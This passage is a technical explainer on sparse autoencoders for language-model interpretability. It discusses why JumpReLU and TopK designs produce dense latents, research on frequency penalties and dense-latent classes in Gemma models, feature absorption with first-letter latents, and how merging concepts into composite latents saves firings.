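JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders tend to have a better tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction than Gated ones, but they also have more dense latents, which fire on a large share of tokens (commonly more than 10%). People often can't tell what these latents mean. The likeliest reason Gated autoencoders have fewer is that they still train their gates with an L1 penalty, which grows with the strength of each firing. It is less clear whether the extra dense latents are a fault, because some of them match signals that the language model carries on most tokens.

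### What a frequent signal costs

Under an L0 penalty, every firing adds $\lambda$ to the loss, so a firing is worth keeping if it removes more than $\lambda$ of squared error. How often the same latent fires on other tokens makes no difference. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that includes several of the people behind JumpReLU, show this by rewriting the penalty for a whole batch. If $f_i$ is the share of tokens on which latent $i$ fires, the average penalty per token is

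$$\lambda\,(f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_M) = \lambda M \bar{f}$$

where $\bar{f}$ is the average firing rate across all $M$ latents. One latent that fires on half of all tokens adds $0.5\lambda$, exactly as much as 500 latents that each fire on one token in a thousand. The penalty depends on the average firing rate but not on the spread.

If a latent fires on a fraction $f$ of tokens, and each firing removes squared error $G$ on average and adds a sparsity penalty $\lambda$, the latent lowers the loss by $f(G - \lambda)$ per token. For the same $G$, a latent that fires on half of all tokens lowers the loss 500 times as much as one that fires on one in a thousand. Since the number of latents is fixed, using one to represent a direction along which nearly every activation varies is one of the most effective ways to lower the loss.

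An L1 penalty has the same bias toward frequent signals but penalizes strong ones more heavily. Suppose a signal has strength 5 on half of all tokens. For a fair comparison, set each penalty so that it would just eliminate a signal of strength 1, which requires $\lambda = 1$ for L0 and $\lambda = 2$ for L1. Under L0, the latent takes the value 5 on each of those tokens, removes the whole squared error of 25 and incurs a penalty of 1. Under L1, it settles at 4, leaves a squared error of 1 and incurs a penalty of 8. Both autoencoders do better with the latent than without it, so L1 doesn't rule out dense latents. But the L1 autoencoder has much more to gain from representing part of the signal another way, such as moving its average into the constant offset $b_{\text{dec}}$. A Gated autoencoder restores the latent's value to 5, but the gate still incurs the penalty of 8.

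The two penalties also act on different parts of the encoder. In a Gated autoencoder, the L1 penalty pushes a latent's gate value down on every token where the gate is open, so latents that fire more often are pushed down more often. In a JumpReLU autoencoder, the L0 penalty acts only on the threshold, and only through tokens whose pre-activations are close to it, so it has almost no effect on a latent whose pre-activations are usually far above the threshold.

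This explanation is plausible but hasn't been tested directly. When a reader asked whether training JumpReLU with an L1 penalty would remove the dense latents, a member of the JumpReLU team guessed that it would, but said they hadn't checked. They had found that using L1 gave a worse trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

TopK has no sparsity penalty, so the only drawback of a latent firing is that it takes up one of the $k$ places on that token. If decoder directions are at right angles, displacing another latent adds the square of that latent's pre-activation to the squared error. Displacing a latent at 0.6 adds 0.36, far less than the 25 removed by capturing a signal of strength 5. TopK also fills all $k$ places on tokens that carry little information, so a latent that slightly reduces error on almost every token can fire there while adding almost no error through displacement.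 The firing rates of all the latents add up to $k$, however unevenly they are spread, and the same holds on average for BatchTopK.

At very large $k$, this leads to an autoencoder that isn't sparse in any useful sense. It can imitate principal component analysis by representing each axis with two latents that point in opposite directions, and nearly all of these latents are dense. The OpenAI researchers who brought TopK to language models saw a partial version of this in GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 numbers. Some autoencoders had many dense latents from about $k = 256$ and especially at $k = 512$, where the latents were also noticeably harder to interpret. At the L0 values researchers normally use, below a few hundred, dense latents are a small minority.

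### How many there are, and why average scores miss them

Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU, TopK and Gated autoencoders on the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B, then ran each on 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens to count the latents that fired often. Among autoencoders that damaged the model's predictions equally, TopK and JumpReLU consistently had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than Gated did, and JumpReLU had about as many as TopK or fewer. The share of such latents was close to zero in the sparsest autoencoders.

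With a cutoff of 1% of tokens, Gated autoencoders had about as many frequent latents as JumpReLU ones, and considerably more at the high-fidelity end. Part of the reason may be that a Gated autoencoder needs a higher L0 to match JumpReLU's fidelity. L0 is the sum of the latents' firing rates, so a higher L0 means that the latents fire more overall. Gated autoencoders have relatively more latents that fire on 1% to 10% of tokens than JumpReLU ones do, and fewer that fire on more than 10%.

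Even in the autoencoders with the highest L0, fewer than 0.06% of the roughly 131,000 latents, or at most about 79, fired on over 10% of tokens. But each of these adds at least 0.1 to L0, so their share of the firings is far larger than their share of the dictionary. For example, if an autoencoder of this width had an L0 of 50 and 40 dense latents that fired on a quarter of all tokens on average, those 40 would make up 0.03% of the dictionary but account for 10 of the 50 latents active on an average token.

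A random sample of latents will mostly miss the dense ones. The automated study of JumpReLU's interpretability drew 1,000 latents from each autoencoder. If 0.06% of latents are dense, such a sample contains 0.6 dense latents on average, and more than half of all samples contain none. The human raters made 405 judgments across all the autoencoders, so at the same rate the expected number of dense latents in the whole study is about 0.24. Even a dense latent that scored 0 on a scale from 0 to 1 would lower the average of 1,000 latents by no more than 0.001. The three designs could therefore receive similar ratings even if their dense latents differed greatly in readability.

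Rajamanoharan and colleagues found dense JumpReLU latents less interpretable than others, though the problem was milder in sparser autoencoders. Cunningham and Conerly had found much the same for TopK in an earlier comparison for Anthropic.

### Does the better frontier depend on dense latents?

Rajamanoharan and colleagues expected that changing JumpReLU's loss could reduce the number of dense latents, but saw no obvious way to do this in TopK. They also suspected that this change might eliminate JumpReLU's lead. They wrote in a footnote that Gated autoencoders plausibly already lie close to the best frontier that an autoencoder without dense latents can reach. If so, JumpReLU's advantage over Gated comes from dense latents and would disappear without them.

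In 2025, Smith and colleagues tried such a change. They added a term to the L0 penalty that grows with the square of each latent's firing rate, giving a penalty of the form

$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} \left( f_i + \frac{f_i^2}{f_0} \right)$$

where $f_0$ is a firing rate that the researcher chooses. For latents that fire much less often than $f_0$, the second term is negligible and the penalty is almost the ordinary L0 penalty. For latents that fire much more often, the second term dominates. Take $f_0 = 0.1$ as an illustration. One more firing costs $\lambda(1 + 2f_i/f_0)$, which is about $1.02\lambda$ for a latent that fires on one token in a thousand and $11\lambda$ for one that fires on half of all tokens.

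Smith and colleagues also considered a simpler penalty on only the squares of the firing rates. But that barely penalizes rare latents, so all the firing rates move toward the average and the autoencoder loses its rare latents as well as its dense ones.

The autoencoders had about 131,000 latents and were trained on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. The new penalty largely eliminated dense latents and barely changed the distribution of firing rates among the rest. At a given L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than with the ordinary penalty but still compared favorably with TopK and Gated autoencoders.

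This result counts against the conjecture. If Gated autoencoders were near the best frontier available without dense latents, a JumpReLU autoencoder without them shouldn't have done better. Dense latents seem to account for some of JumpReLU's lead, since removing them worsened its scores, but apparently not for most of it. However, the evidence comes from a single layer of one model, and the conclusion depends on the penalty having removed the dense signals instead of dividing them among more latents.

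### Weighting interpretability by how often a latent fires

To see whether the change had made the latents more readable, Smith and colleagues needed a score that dense latents could affect. They weighted each latent by its firing rate. If latent $i$ has interpretability score $s_i$, the weighted average is

$$\frac{f_1 s_1 + f_2 s_2 + \dots + f_M s_M}{f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_M}$$

The weighted average is the expected score of a latent picked at random from all the firings in a text, rather than from the dictionary as in the usual average. If the 40 dense latents in the imagined autoencoder score 0.2 and all the others score 0.8, the usual average is 0.7998 and the weighted average is 0.68.

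In a more extreme example from Smith and colleagues, an autoencoder could use nearly all its latents for particular pairs of adjacent words and reconstruct everything else with a few uninterpretable latents. Its average interpretability across latents would be excellent, although most of the activation would remain unexplained.

The individual scores came from an automated test much like the one in the JumpReLU paper, except that it also included passages where the latent does not fire.

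The usual averages of the interpretability scores showed no clear pattern, with Gated and TopK slightly ahead of the JumpReLU variants. The weighted averages differed more. JumpReLU with the frequency penalty tended to score higher than ordinary JumpReLU, but Gated autoencoders, despite their weaker frontier, scored best of all at low L0, where people most want to use autoencoders. Scores for nearly every design fell as L0 rose, but those for JumpReLU with the frequency penalty began to rise again beyond a certain L0. Smith and colleagues had no good explanation for this. They also found that latents that fired more often were generally harder to interpret at every level of sparsity, although some frequent latents in the penalized autoencoders had high scores.

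Google DeepMind has since used a version of the penalty in the autoencoders it released for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a main penalty that steers L0 toward a target and a secondary penalty on latents that fire often.

Smith and colleagues were unsure that the penalty improves autoencoders, partly because it might only split a dense latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret. Such a split lowers the penalty. With $f_0 = 0.1$, a latent that fires on half of all tokens adds $3\lambda$ to the loss, while five latents that divide the same firings, each firing on 10% of tokens, add only $\lambda$ in total. The reconstruction is unchanged if all five have the original decoder direction. The researchers also noted that Gated autoencoders might be splitting dense latents too, in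 which case a low count of dense latents would be misleading for both designs.

A reader of their post objected to the aim itself, arguing that dense latents might be the axes of a subspace that the model uses on most tokens. Such axes would fire often and look meaningless at a glance. Splitting them could raise interpretability scores while moving the autoencoder further from the model's own features. The reader also saw no principled reason to care about the spread of firing rates. The ordinary sparsity penalty has a rationale, since using fewer latents gives a shorter description of each activation. One of the researchers replied that training methods without a principled basis often work well in machine learning, if the evaluation measures what people care about. The reader accepted that but doubted that automated interpretability scores meet this condition.

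### The case that dense latents are features

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest defense of dense latents. Rajamanoharan, who led the work on both JumpReLU and the frequency penalty, is a co-author.

Their first piece of evidence is that dense latents tend to come in opposed pairs. For each latent, they looked for a partner whose encoder and decoder weights point the opposite way, using the score

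$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i} \; \cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

where $e_i$ is the latent's row of encoder weights and $d_i$ its decoder direction. Two exactly opposed latents have both cosines at −1 and score 1. Two identical latents would also score 1, but Sun and colleagues checked that the high scores came from opposed pairs. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern appeared in both TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders, and in both GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B.

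A pair like this makes sense if activations vary in both directions along a line. A latent can't be negative, so one latent can represent only half of the line. With two opposed latents, each fires when the activation is on its side of the average. At most one of them fires on each token, and neither fires when the activation is close to the average.

The OpenAI researchers had noticed opposed pairs among the densest latents of GPT-2 small and interpreted them less favorably. The less dense latent in each pair always seemed uninterpretable, and they conjectured that it canceled false firings of the other, which would be a failure of training. A latent can cancel another only by firing on the same token, whereas latents that share a line should fire on different tokens. Some of Sun and colleagues' examples fit the shared-line explanation, because the active latent switches when the topic of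 the text changes, but that doesn't establish it for every pair.

Their main experiment tested whether dense latents depend on the data or only on the training procedure. They trained a TopK autoencoder on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and identified the subspace that its dense latents span. Then they removed that subspace from the activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. As a control, they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of latents that weren't dense. They repeated this at widths of 16,384 and 32,768. The control autoencoders still had many dense latents, but the ones trained without the dense subspace had almost none. In every run, the number of dense latents leveled off early, and longer training didn't reduce it.

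The experiment is good evidence that dense latents reconstruct something specific in the activations, because they should have reappeared if the training procedure produced them regardless of the data. It is weaker evidence that each dense latent is a feature. The incentive described above would lead to the same result, since removing the directions along which most activations vary also removes the benefit of firing on most tokens, even if those directions contained a blend of many rarer features. Sun and colleagues accept that some dense latents may be noisy mixtures of this kind and say that distinguishing such mixtures from features is an open problem.

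### What the dense latents represent

Sun and colleagues therefore also tried to find out what individual dense latents do. They examined the dense latents of JumpReLU autoencoders with about 16,000 latents for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and identified six classes:

| Class | What the latents track | Where they are common |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Early layers; position in the text also later |
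| Context-binding | Whichever of two ideas in the current text is active | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | Last layers |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | Final layer |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Early layers |
| Principal-component | The direction in which activations vary most | Many layers |

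The evidence is better for some classes of latents than for others. Predicting a period requires information about position in the sentence, so it makes sense for a model to represent position on every token. The paragraph latents kept tracking real paragraphs when the researchers inserted extra line breaks, which suggests that they represent more than the line-break character.

Nullspace latents can matter to the model even though the passages on which they fire have no obvious theme. An interpretability test based on passages would therefore give them a low score. Their encoder weights lie partly in directions that contribute almost nothing when the model's final matrix converts activations into scores for each possible next token. But when Sun and colleagues removed some of these directions from the activations, the model became more or less certain about the next token. The effect shrank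 when they held the model's final rescaling step fixed, so the model seems to use the directions to adjust its confidence through that step. At layer 25, nullspace latents made up 40% of all dense latents, although some of them had hardly any effect on the model's certainty.

Context-binding latents are harder to classify. One pair in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues tested such pairs by pushing the model's activations toward one latent or the other while it continued a text. A language model judge then decided which latent's passages the continuation resembled more. For the most responsive pairs, the judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the passages came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. The latents may work as slots that hold whatever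 idea is current, or they may represent a general property that nobody has identified. If they are slots, no fixed description would fit them, and latents in this part of the model would not each represent one concept, as is usually hoped.

The layer 25 results also suggest that dense latents can be a larger share than in the Gemma 2 9B autoencoders. Sun and colleagues found 21 dense alphabet latents there, which were 20% of the layer's dense latents. The layer therefore had about 105 dense latents out of 16,384, or 0.6%, ten times the upper limit Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported. The last layers have unusually many dense latents, but width probably matters too. A wider autoencoder adds mostly rare latents, so the dense ones become a smaller fraction even if their number hardly changes.

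Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents they examined, and they chose their classification cutoffs partly for illustration. Their paper's title is too broad for this evidence.

The OpenAI researchers' inspection of GPT-2 small offers some independent support. At layer 8, the same dense latents recurred in autoencoders with different widths and training settings. The densest, active on about 40% of tokens, fired more strongly later in a text. The next densest, active on about 35%, fired more strongly near the beginning. Both apparently would have fired on more tokens if TopK hadn't cut off their weaker activations. Another latent, active on about 20% of tokens, fired most strongly on repetitive text such as lists of dates or chess moves, but a random sample of its activations seemed unrelated to repetition.

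### Which dense latents lower feature quality

A latent should fire often if its feature is present often. Latents for nouns or for position in the text should therefore be dense, and lacking them would be a fault in the autoencoder. Matryoshka autoencoders, whose first latents must also reconstruct the activation on their own, may represent such features better. The post *a bunch of matryoshka saes* predicts, without measuring it, that they will be much better at finding frequent concepts like parts of speech, which standard autoencoders split among more specific latents.

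A dense latent does lower feature quality if it fires when its feature is absent. The clearest example is the third densest latent in GPT-2 small, which detects the first token of a text. Its value is about 14.7 on first tokens, but it also fires weakly on others, so it is active on about 30% of all tokens. The OpenAI researchers used texts of 64 tokens, in which only 1.6% of tokens come first. About 95% of this latent's firings are therefore false, even though the feature is real. The researchers suspected that the weak firings were interference from other directions. A higher threshold for this one latent could remove them, but TopK keeps the $k$ largest values on each token, even if some are small.

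Dense latents can also have the wrong directions, and optimizing for sparsity does little to prevent this. Suppose two features are present on nearly every token. Two latents could represent one feature each, or each could represent a different mixture of the two. Both latents fire on nearly every token either way, so L0 and reconstruction can be identical. Sun and colleagues make this point about dense latents in general, and they found that latents for position in a sentence were hard to separate from latents for position in a paragraph. Anyone who used a mixed latent to detect or change one feature would also detect or change the other. A dense latent that sums many rare features has the same problem, and those features also no longer have latents of their own.

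Nobody has yet classified the *extra* dense latents in TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders this way. Sun and colleagues classified latents from JumpReLU autoencoders only, so their results don't show whether Gated autoencoders lack the position and confidence latents or mainly lack the mixtures and false firings. Gated autoencoders have better frequency-weighted scores at low L0, but they would in either case, because a confidence latent is as hard to explain from example passages as a mixture is. A better test would match dense latents across designs trained on the same activations, then check whether the ones missing from the Gated autoencoder affect the model's behavior in a consistent way.

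## Why does a tighter sparsity limit make general latents miss cases?

Some latents stay off when their feature is present. One cause is absorption, in which a general latent stops firing on cases that a more specific latent covers. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the problem in *A is for Absorption* and traced it to the sparsity limit. If one feature never occurs without another, the autoencoder can represent both with a single latent, which lowers L0 and need not harm the reconstruction.

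### How absorption saves a firing

Suppose a general feature, such as "starts with S", is present on 10% of tokens, and a specific feature that implies it, such as the word "short", is present on 2%. Let their directions $g$ and $s$ be orthogonal unit vectors, and assume each feature has strength 1 whenever it is present. The activation is then $g$ on 8% of tokens and $g + s$ on 2%.

If each feature has its own latent, the two latents contribute 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12 to L0. But the specific latent could have the decoder direction $(g + s)/\sqrt{2}$, which also has length 1. When it fires at $\sqrt{2}$, it adds $g + s$ to the reconstruction on its own, so the general latent can stay off.

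| | Tokens with $g$ only (8%) | Tokens with $g + s$ (2%) | L0 of the pair | Recall of the general latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | general at 1 | general at 1, specific at 1 | 0.12 | 100% |
| Absorption | general at 1 | specific at 1.41 | 0.10 | 80% |

Both solutions reconstruct every activation perfectly. The second is also easy for an ordinary encoder to compute. If the general latent's encoder weights are $g - s$, its pre-activation is 1 on $g$ and 0 on $g + s$.

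An L1 penalty favors absorption too. On tokens with both features, the latent activations add up to 2 if the latents are separate and to 1.41 after absorption. Absorption also lowers the sum when the features differ in strength, because $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$ is less than $a + b$ for any positive strengths $a$ and $b$. The original ReLU design therefore favors absorption, as the newer ones do.

Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this for L1. They vary the degree of absorption $\delta$ from 0 to 1. The specific latent has the direction $s + \delta g$, and the general latent fires at $1 - \delta$ on shared tokens. The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, while the sum of the two latents' activations falls from 2 to 1. Part of that fall occurs because the specific latent's decoder direction grows longer than 1. If its length is held at 1, the sum is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$,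 which still falls steadily, from 2 to 1.41. Training with an L1 penalty can therefore produce absorption gradually. The number of active latents falls only at $\delta = 1$, when the general latent stops firing on shared tokens.

In this idealized case, absorption adds no reconstruction error, so even a very weak penalty would favor it. A tighter limit matters because real features vary in strength. Suppose the general feature's strength on the shared tokens varies around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, while the specific feature stays at 1. The single latent can only add the two directions in equal amounts, which leaves an average squared error of at least 0.02, half the variance. Separate latents avoid this error but need one more firing. Under an L0 penalty, absorption lowers the total loss only if $\lambda$ is above 0.02. In a TopK autoencoder, the extra firing displaces another latent,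 which is likely to be more useful when $k$ is smaller.

A wider autoencoder can make the general latent miss more cases because it has more latents available for specific features, and each of them can fire in place of the general latent. If the general feature is present on 10% of tokens and four specific features each cover a different 2%, the general latent would fire only on the remaining 2%, giving it a recall of 20%.

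### Absorption with known features

Chanin and colleagues tested this on artificial activations made from four features with perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. One feature was present on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When the features occurred independently, a ReLU autoencoder with four latents recovered all of them. The researchers then made one of the rarer features occur only together with the common one, without changing how often it occurred. The rarer feature's latent took on the sum of both directions, and the common feature's latent stopped firing whenever the rarer feature was present, which reduced its recall to 80%, as in the example above. The common feature's latent still had exactly the right decoder direction, so a test of directions alone would not have revealed the fault.

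When the common feature's strength varied, absorption became partial. The specific latent supplied about 0.78 of the common feature, and the general latent fired weakly to make up the difference. The general latent fired at 0.22 when the common feature's strength was 1.0, at 0.12 when it was 0.9, and not at all when it was 0.75. Partial absorption also appeared when the rarer feature occurred without the common one 5% of the time, so it doesn't require the two to occur together every time the rarer one appears.

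A BatchTopK autoencoder also showed absorption, although its loss has no L1 term. The experiment used 12 features and set $k$ to 2. An average input contained 2.14 features, based on the frequencies that Chanin and colleagues give, which is slightly more than the autoencoder could represent separately. With absorption, an average input needs 1.90 latents, which is within the limit. The experiment doesn't show whether BatchTopK would also absorb if $k$ were large enough for every feature.

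### The missing "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real language model, Gemma-2-2B. They needed a general feature with reliable labels, so they chose the first letter of a token. The label is known for every token made of English letters, and the model can output the letter when prompted with a few examples. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the model's activations and used its direction as a stand-in for the model's own feature. They then examined autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of JumpReLU autoencoders.

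In one of these autoencoders, at layer 3 with an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looks like a detector for "starts with S", with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81. It fires on most tokens that begin with S but not on "short", even though the probe classifies that token correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead.

Latent 1085's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But on "short", latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510 usually does, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction.

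The researchers also checked whether the model uses this component. They set each latent to zero in turn and measured the change in the gap between the model's score for the correct letter and its average score for the other letters. Zeroing latent 1085 reduced the gap by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect of less than 0.5. The large effect disappeared when they removed the S direction from latent 1085 before repeating the test. The information that "short" starts with S was therefore passing through a latent that anyone reading its top examples would label "short".

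### How absorption differs from feature splitting

Wider autoencoders often replace one general latent with several specific ones, which Bricken and colleagues called feature splitting. In a Gemma Scope autoencoder for layer 0, one latent fires on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L". *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of an autoencoder with latents for commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general. The paper's example of absorption is a latent for female names that doesn't fire on "Lily" because another latent detects that name.

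*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines splitting as several specific latents together firing on roughly the same cases as a broader latent in a smaller autoencoder, with little overlap among the specific latents.

Absorption can meet this definition too, since a latent for "starts with S, except short" and a latent for "short" divide the S words between them without overlap. In practice, absorption differs from harmless splitting in whether a person can predict where each latent will fire. The uppercase and lowercase latents follow a clear rule, and a user who wants all L words can combine them, but nothing about latent 6510 suggests that "short" is an exception. Chanin and colleagues therefore treat absorption as a harmful kind of splitting, though they consider splitting in general often harmless.

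### Measuring the absorption rate

A measure of absorption has to avoid counting harmless splits and ordinary misses. Chanin and colleagues use the following procedure for each letter:

1. Find the main latents. Start with the latent that best predicts the letter, and add another as long as it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. In the L example, this step accepts both the uppercase and lowercase latents.
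2. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fires.
3. On each of these tokens, estimate the effect of zeroing every active latent. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is then

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed tokens}}{\text{tokens the probe classifies correctly}}$$

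For example, the probe might recognize 1,000 S tokens, of which the main latents miss 150. If 90 of those misses meet the criteria in step 3, the absorption rate is 9% (90 of 1,000). The other 60 misses lower recall but don't count as absorption.

This rate is conservative because it leaves out cases where several latents share the missing letter and cases where a main latent still fires weakly. The measurement works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. After that, the model has already copied the letter to the position where it will give its answer, so zeroing latents on the original token has little effect.

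Karvonen and colleagues removed these restrictions in *SAEBench*. Instead of zeroing latents, they measure how much of the letter's direction each one adds to the reconstruction. If the main latents contribute $M$ and other latents contribute $A$, the score for a token is

$$\frac{A}{A + M}$$

provided that the main latents fall short of the amount in the activation. The score is 1 for "short", where latent 6510 contributes nothing, and would be about 0.78 in the toy case of partial absorption. This version can err in the other direction. With the settings in *SAEBench*, any other active latent counts if its direction leans even slightly toward the letter's, so accidental overlaps between decoder directions add to the score.

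### How absorption varies with L0 and width

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested on a language model. In Gemma Scope, the rate was higher in autoencoders with lower L0 and in wider ones. It varied widely between letters but showed no obvious pattern across layers. To check that the problem wasn't specific to one release, they trained ReLU autoencoders on early layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK autoencoders on Llama 3.2 1B, and found absorption in these too.

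The *SAEBench* results show the same trends. Absorption fell as L0 rose, and it worsened as width grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, though only slightly for Matryoshka autoencoders. It also worsened in Gemma Scope autoencoders between widths of 16,000 and 1 million. The agreement between the two measures makes the L0 trend more credible because they have different biases. The original rate may miss more absorption at high L0, where more latents can jointly represent a missing letter. The *SAEBench* score counts this shared absorption and still falls as L0 rises, even though accidental overlaps should, if anything, inflate it at high L0.

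*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* reports that, on Gemma-2-2B, a general latent fires together with its specific latent in most cases once L0 reaches 160.

Absolute absorption rates differ greatly between studies. On Gemma-2-2B, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports an absorption rate of 0.49 for BatchTopK autoencoders at an L0 of 40, which also split each letter across three latents on average. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) reports a mean full-absorption score of 0.10 across letters for a residual-stream autoencoder at layer 12 of the same model. The standard deviation was also 0.10, so some letters must have had much higher scores than others.

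An absorption score can depend as much on the choice of measure as on L0, so a single figure is hard to interpret without knowing both. For an autoencoder trained on the MLP output of that layer, the same paper reports 0.04 for full absorption and 0.35 for the average share of a letter that other latents take over.

Raising L0 reduces absorption but tends to lower precision. In Gemma Scope, first-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall at low L0, and the reverse at high L0. The average F1 score was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these values as optimal, because the best L0 differed by letter. For the rare letter Z, the lowest available L0 was best. No autoencoder had a latent that matched the linear probe.

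### What absorption costs a user

For someone using a latent as a detector, the main danger of absorption is that the misses are systematic. If a latent for deceptive text had a recall of 80%, the missed 20% could be one entire kind of deception, for which the autoencoder has a more specific latent. Even a long passage of that kind might never trigger the general latent, though it probably would if the misses were random. Lowering the firing threshold may not help, since in the worked example the general latent's pre-activation on the missed tokens is exactly zero.

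A user with labeled data can work around the problem by training a probe on several latents, which can include the specific ones. In tests on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that probe accuracy rose with the number of latents on almost all datasets. Probes also tended to do better with autoencoders of higher L0, while width hardly mattered. The L0 result fits with absorption harming detection, but better reconstruction at higher L0 could also explain it. Needing a labeled dataset and many latents also removes much of the convenience of a latent that stands for one concept.

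Absorption also complicates circuit tracing, in which researchers look for a small set of latents that together carry out a computation. A circuit for naming first letters should need one latent for S, but with absorption it also needs latent 1085 for "short" and a different latent for every other absorbed word. The role of latent 1085 is also hard to understand from its label, "short".

Edits to the model can fail for a similar reason. Chanin and colleagues tried to make Gemma-2-2B name the wrong first letter by zeroing the latent for the true letter and activating the latent for another. This worked best in layers 7 to 9, with the narrower autoencoders and an L0 of 75 to 150. Even then, the edit succeeded completely on some tokens and had no effect on others. Absorption would produce this pattern, since zeroing a latent that is already off changes nothing. However, the researchers didn't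 test whether the unaffected tokens were the absorbed ones.

### How far the evidence reaches

The argument for absorption applies to any pair of features where one implies the other, but the measurements on real models come largely from spelling. Spelling may be an especially bad case, because every word has exactly one first letter and autoencoders have many latents that each respond to a single word, so many latents could absorb each letter. Absorption might be rarer for features like "mammal" or "legal text". The Arabic-script latent that missed "al-" is consistent with absorption, but it is one example, and nobody showed that the latent firing in its place had taken over its direction.

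Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, go beyond spelling. They study families of nouns, such as fruit with its members apple, banana and pear, in TopK autoencoders for Pythia-160m. However, they use "absorption" for something close to the reverse, where one direction for the whole family replaces separate directions for its members. They calculate when this lowers the loss under an L0 penalty. If $k$ members of a family are present together and each differs from the shared direction by an amount $\alpha$, a single shared latent is cheaper when

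$$\lambda \geq \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}$$

Zhang and colleagues found that the decoder directions followed the predicted ordering on families they had set aside for testing, with correlations of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. This suggests that sparsity limits also affect how autoencoders represent ordinary categories. The correlations don't measure how often a latent for "fruit" fails to fire on "apple", and Zhang and colleagues warn against confusing the different meanings of "absorption".

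The tests have had limited scrutiny. Chanin's 2026 audit of *SAEBench* left out the absorption score because that score diagnoses one specific failure, so the audit doesn't estimate how noisy the score is. Karvonen and colleagues found that several of their label-based tests, including absorption, behaved quite differently on Pythia-160m than on Gemma-2-2B. They suspect the smaller model represents spelling and similar concepts too weakly for these tests to work well.

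A lower L0 also worsens reconstruction, increases splitting and, in a JumpReLU autoencoder, usually comes with higher thresholds, which cut off weak firings. The drop in recall at low L0 therefore can't all be attributed to absorption. The absorption measures partly address this problem by requiring other latents to supply the missing letter, and the toy experiments show that the mechanism works without these other changes.

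This evidence suggests that lowering L0 worsens absorption within a design, but not that designs with better frontiers absorb more. Training for sparsity rewards absorption in every design, and in *SAEBench* the ReLU autoencoders, which reconstructed worst, also had the worst absorption scores. A better frontier can still lead to more absorption if people use it to lower L0 instead of improving reconstruction.

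## When does it pay to merge separate concepts into one latent?

Absorption saves a firing because one concept implies another. An autoencoder can also save firings on concepts that vary independently, such as color and shape, by giving each combination its own composite latent. For example, it can use one latent for "blue square" instead of separate latents for "blue" and "square". Merging takes more latents, so it is worthwhile mainly when the autoencoder is wide, the sparsity limit is tight and the combination is common.

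### Six latents or nine

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the trade-off with objects that come in three colors and three shapes. Suppose the language model has a feature for each color and each shape, the six feature directions are orthogonal unit vectors, and each feature has a strength of 1 when present. The activation for a blue square is then $b + s$, where $b$ is the direction for blue and $s$ is the direction for square.

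An autoencoder with six latents, one per feature, reconstructs every object perfectly using two latents per object, so L0 is 2. With nine latents, it can instead give each combination its own decoder direction, such as $(b + s)/\sqrt{2}$ for blue squares. That latent fires at $\sqrt{2}$ and reconstructs the whole activation alone, so L0 is 1.

The encoder can easily compute this. If each latent's encoder weights match its decoder direction, a blue square produces a pre-activation of 1.41 in its own latent, 0.71 in the four latents that share its color or shape, and 0 in the other four. Any threshold between 0.71 and 1.41 leaves only the right latent on, and so does TopK with $k = 1$. An L1 penalty also favors the merger, for the same reason it favors absorption.

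In general, $m$ colors and $n$ shapes need $m + n$ separate latents or $m \times n$ combined ones:

| Concepts | Separate latents | L0 | Combined latents | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 colors, 3 shapes | 6 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| 10 colors, 10 shapes | 20 | 2 | 100 | 1 |
| 100 colors, 100 shapes | 200 | 2 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 3 colors, 3 shapes, 3 sizes | 9 | 3 | 27 | 1 |

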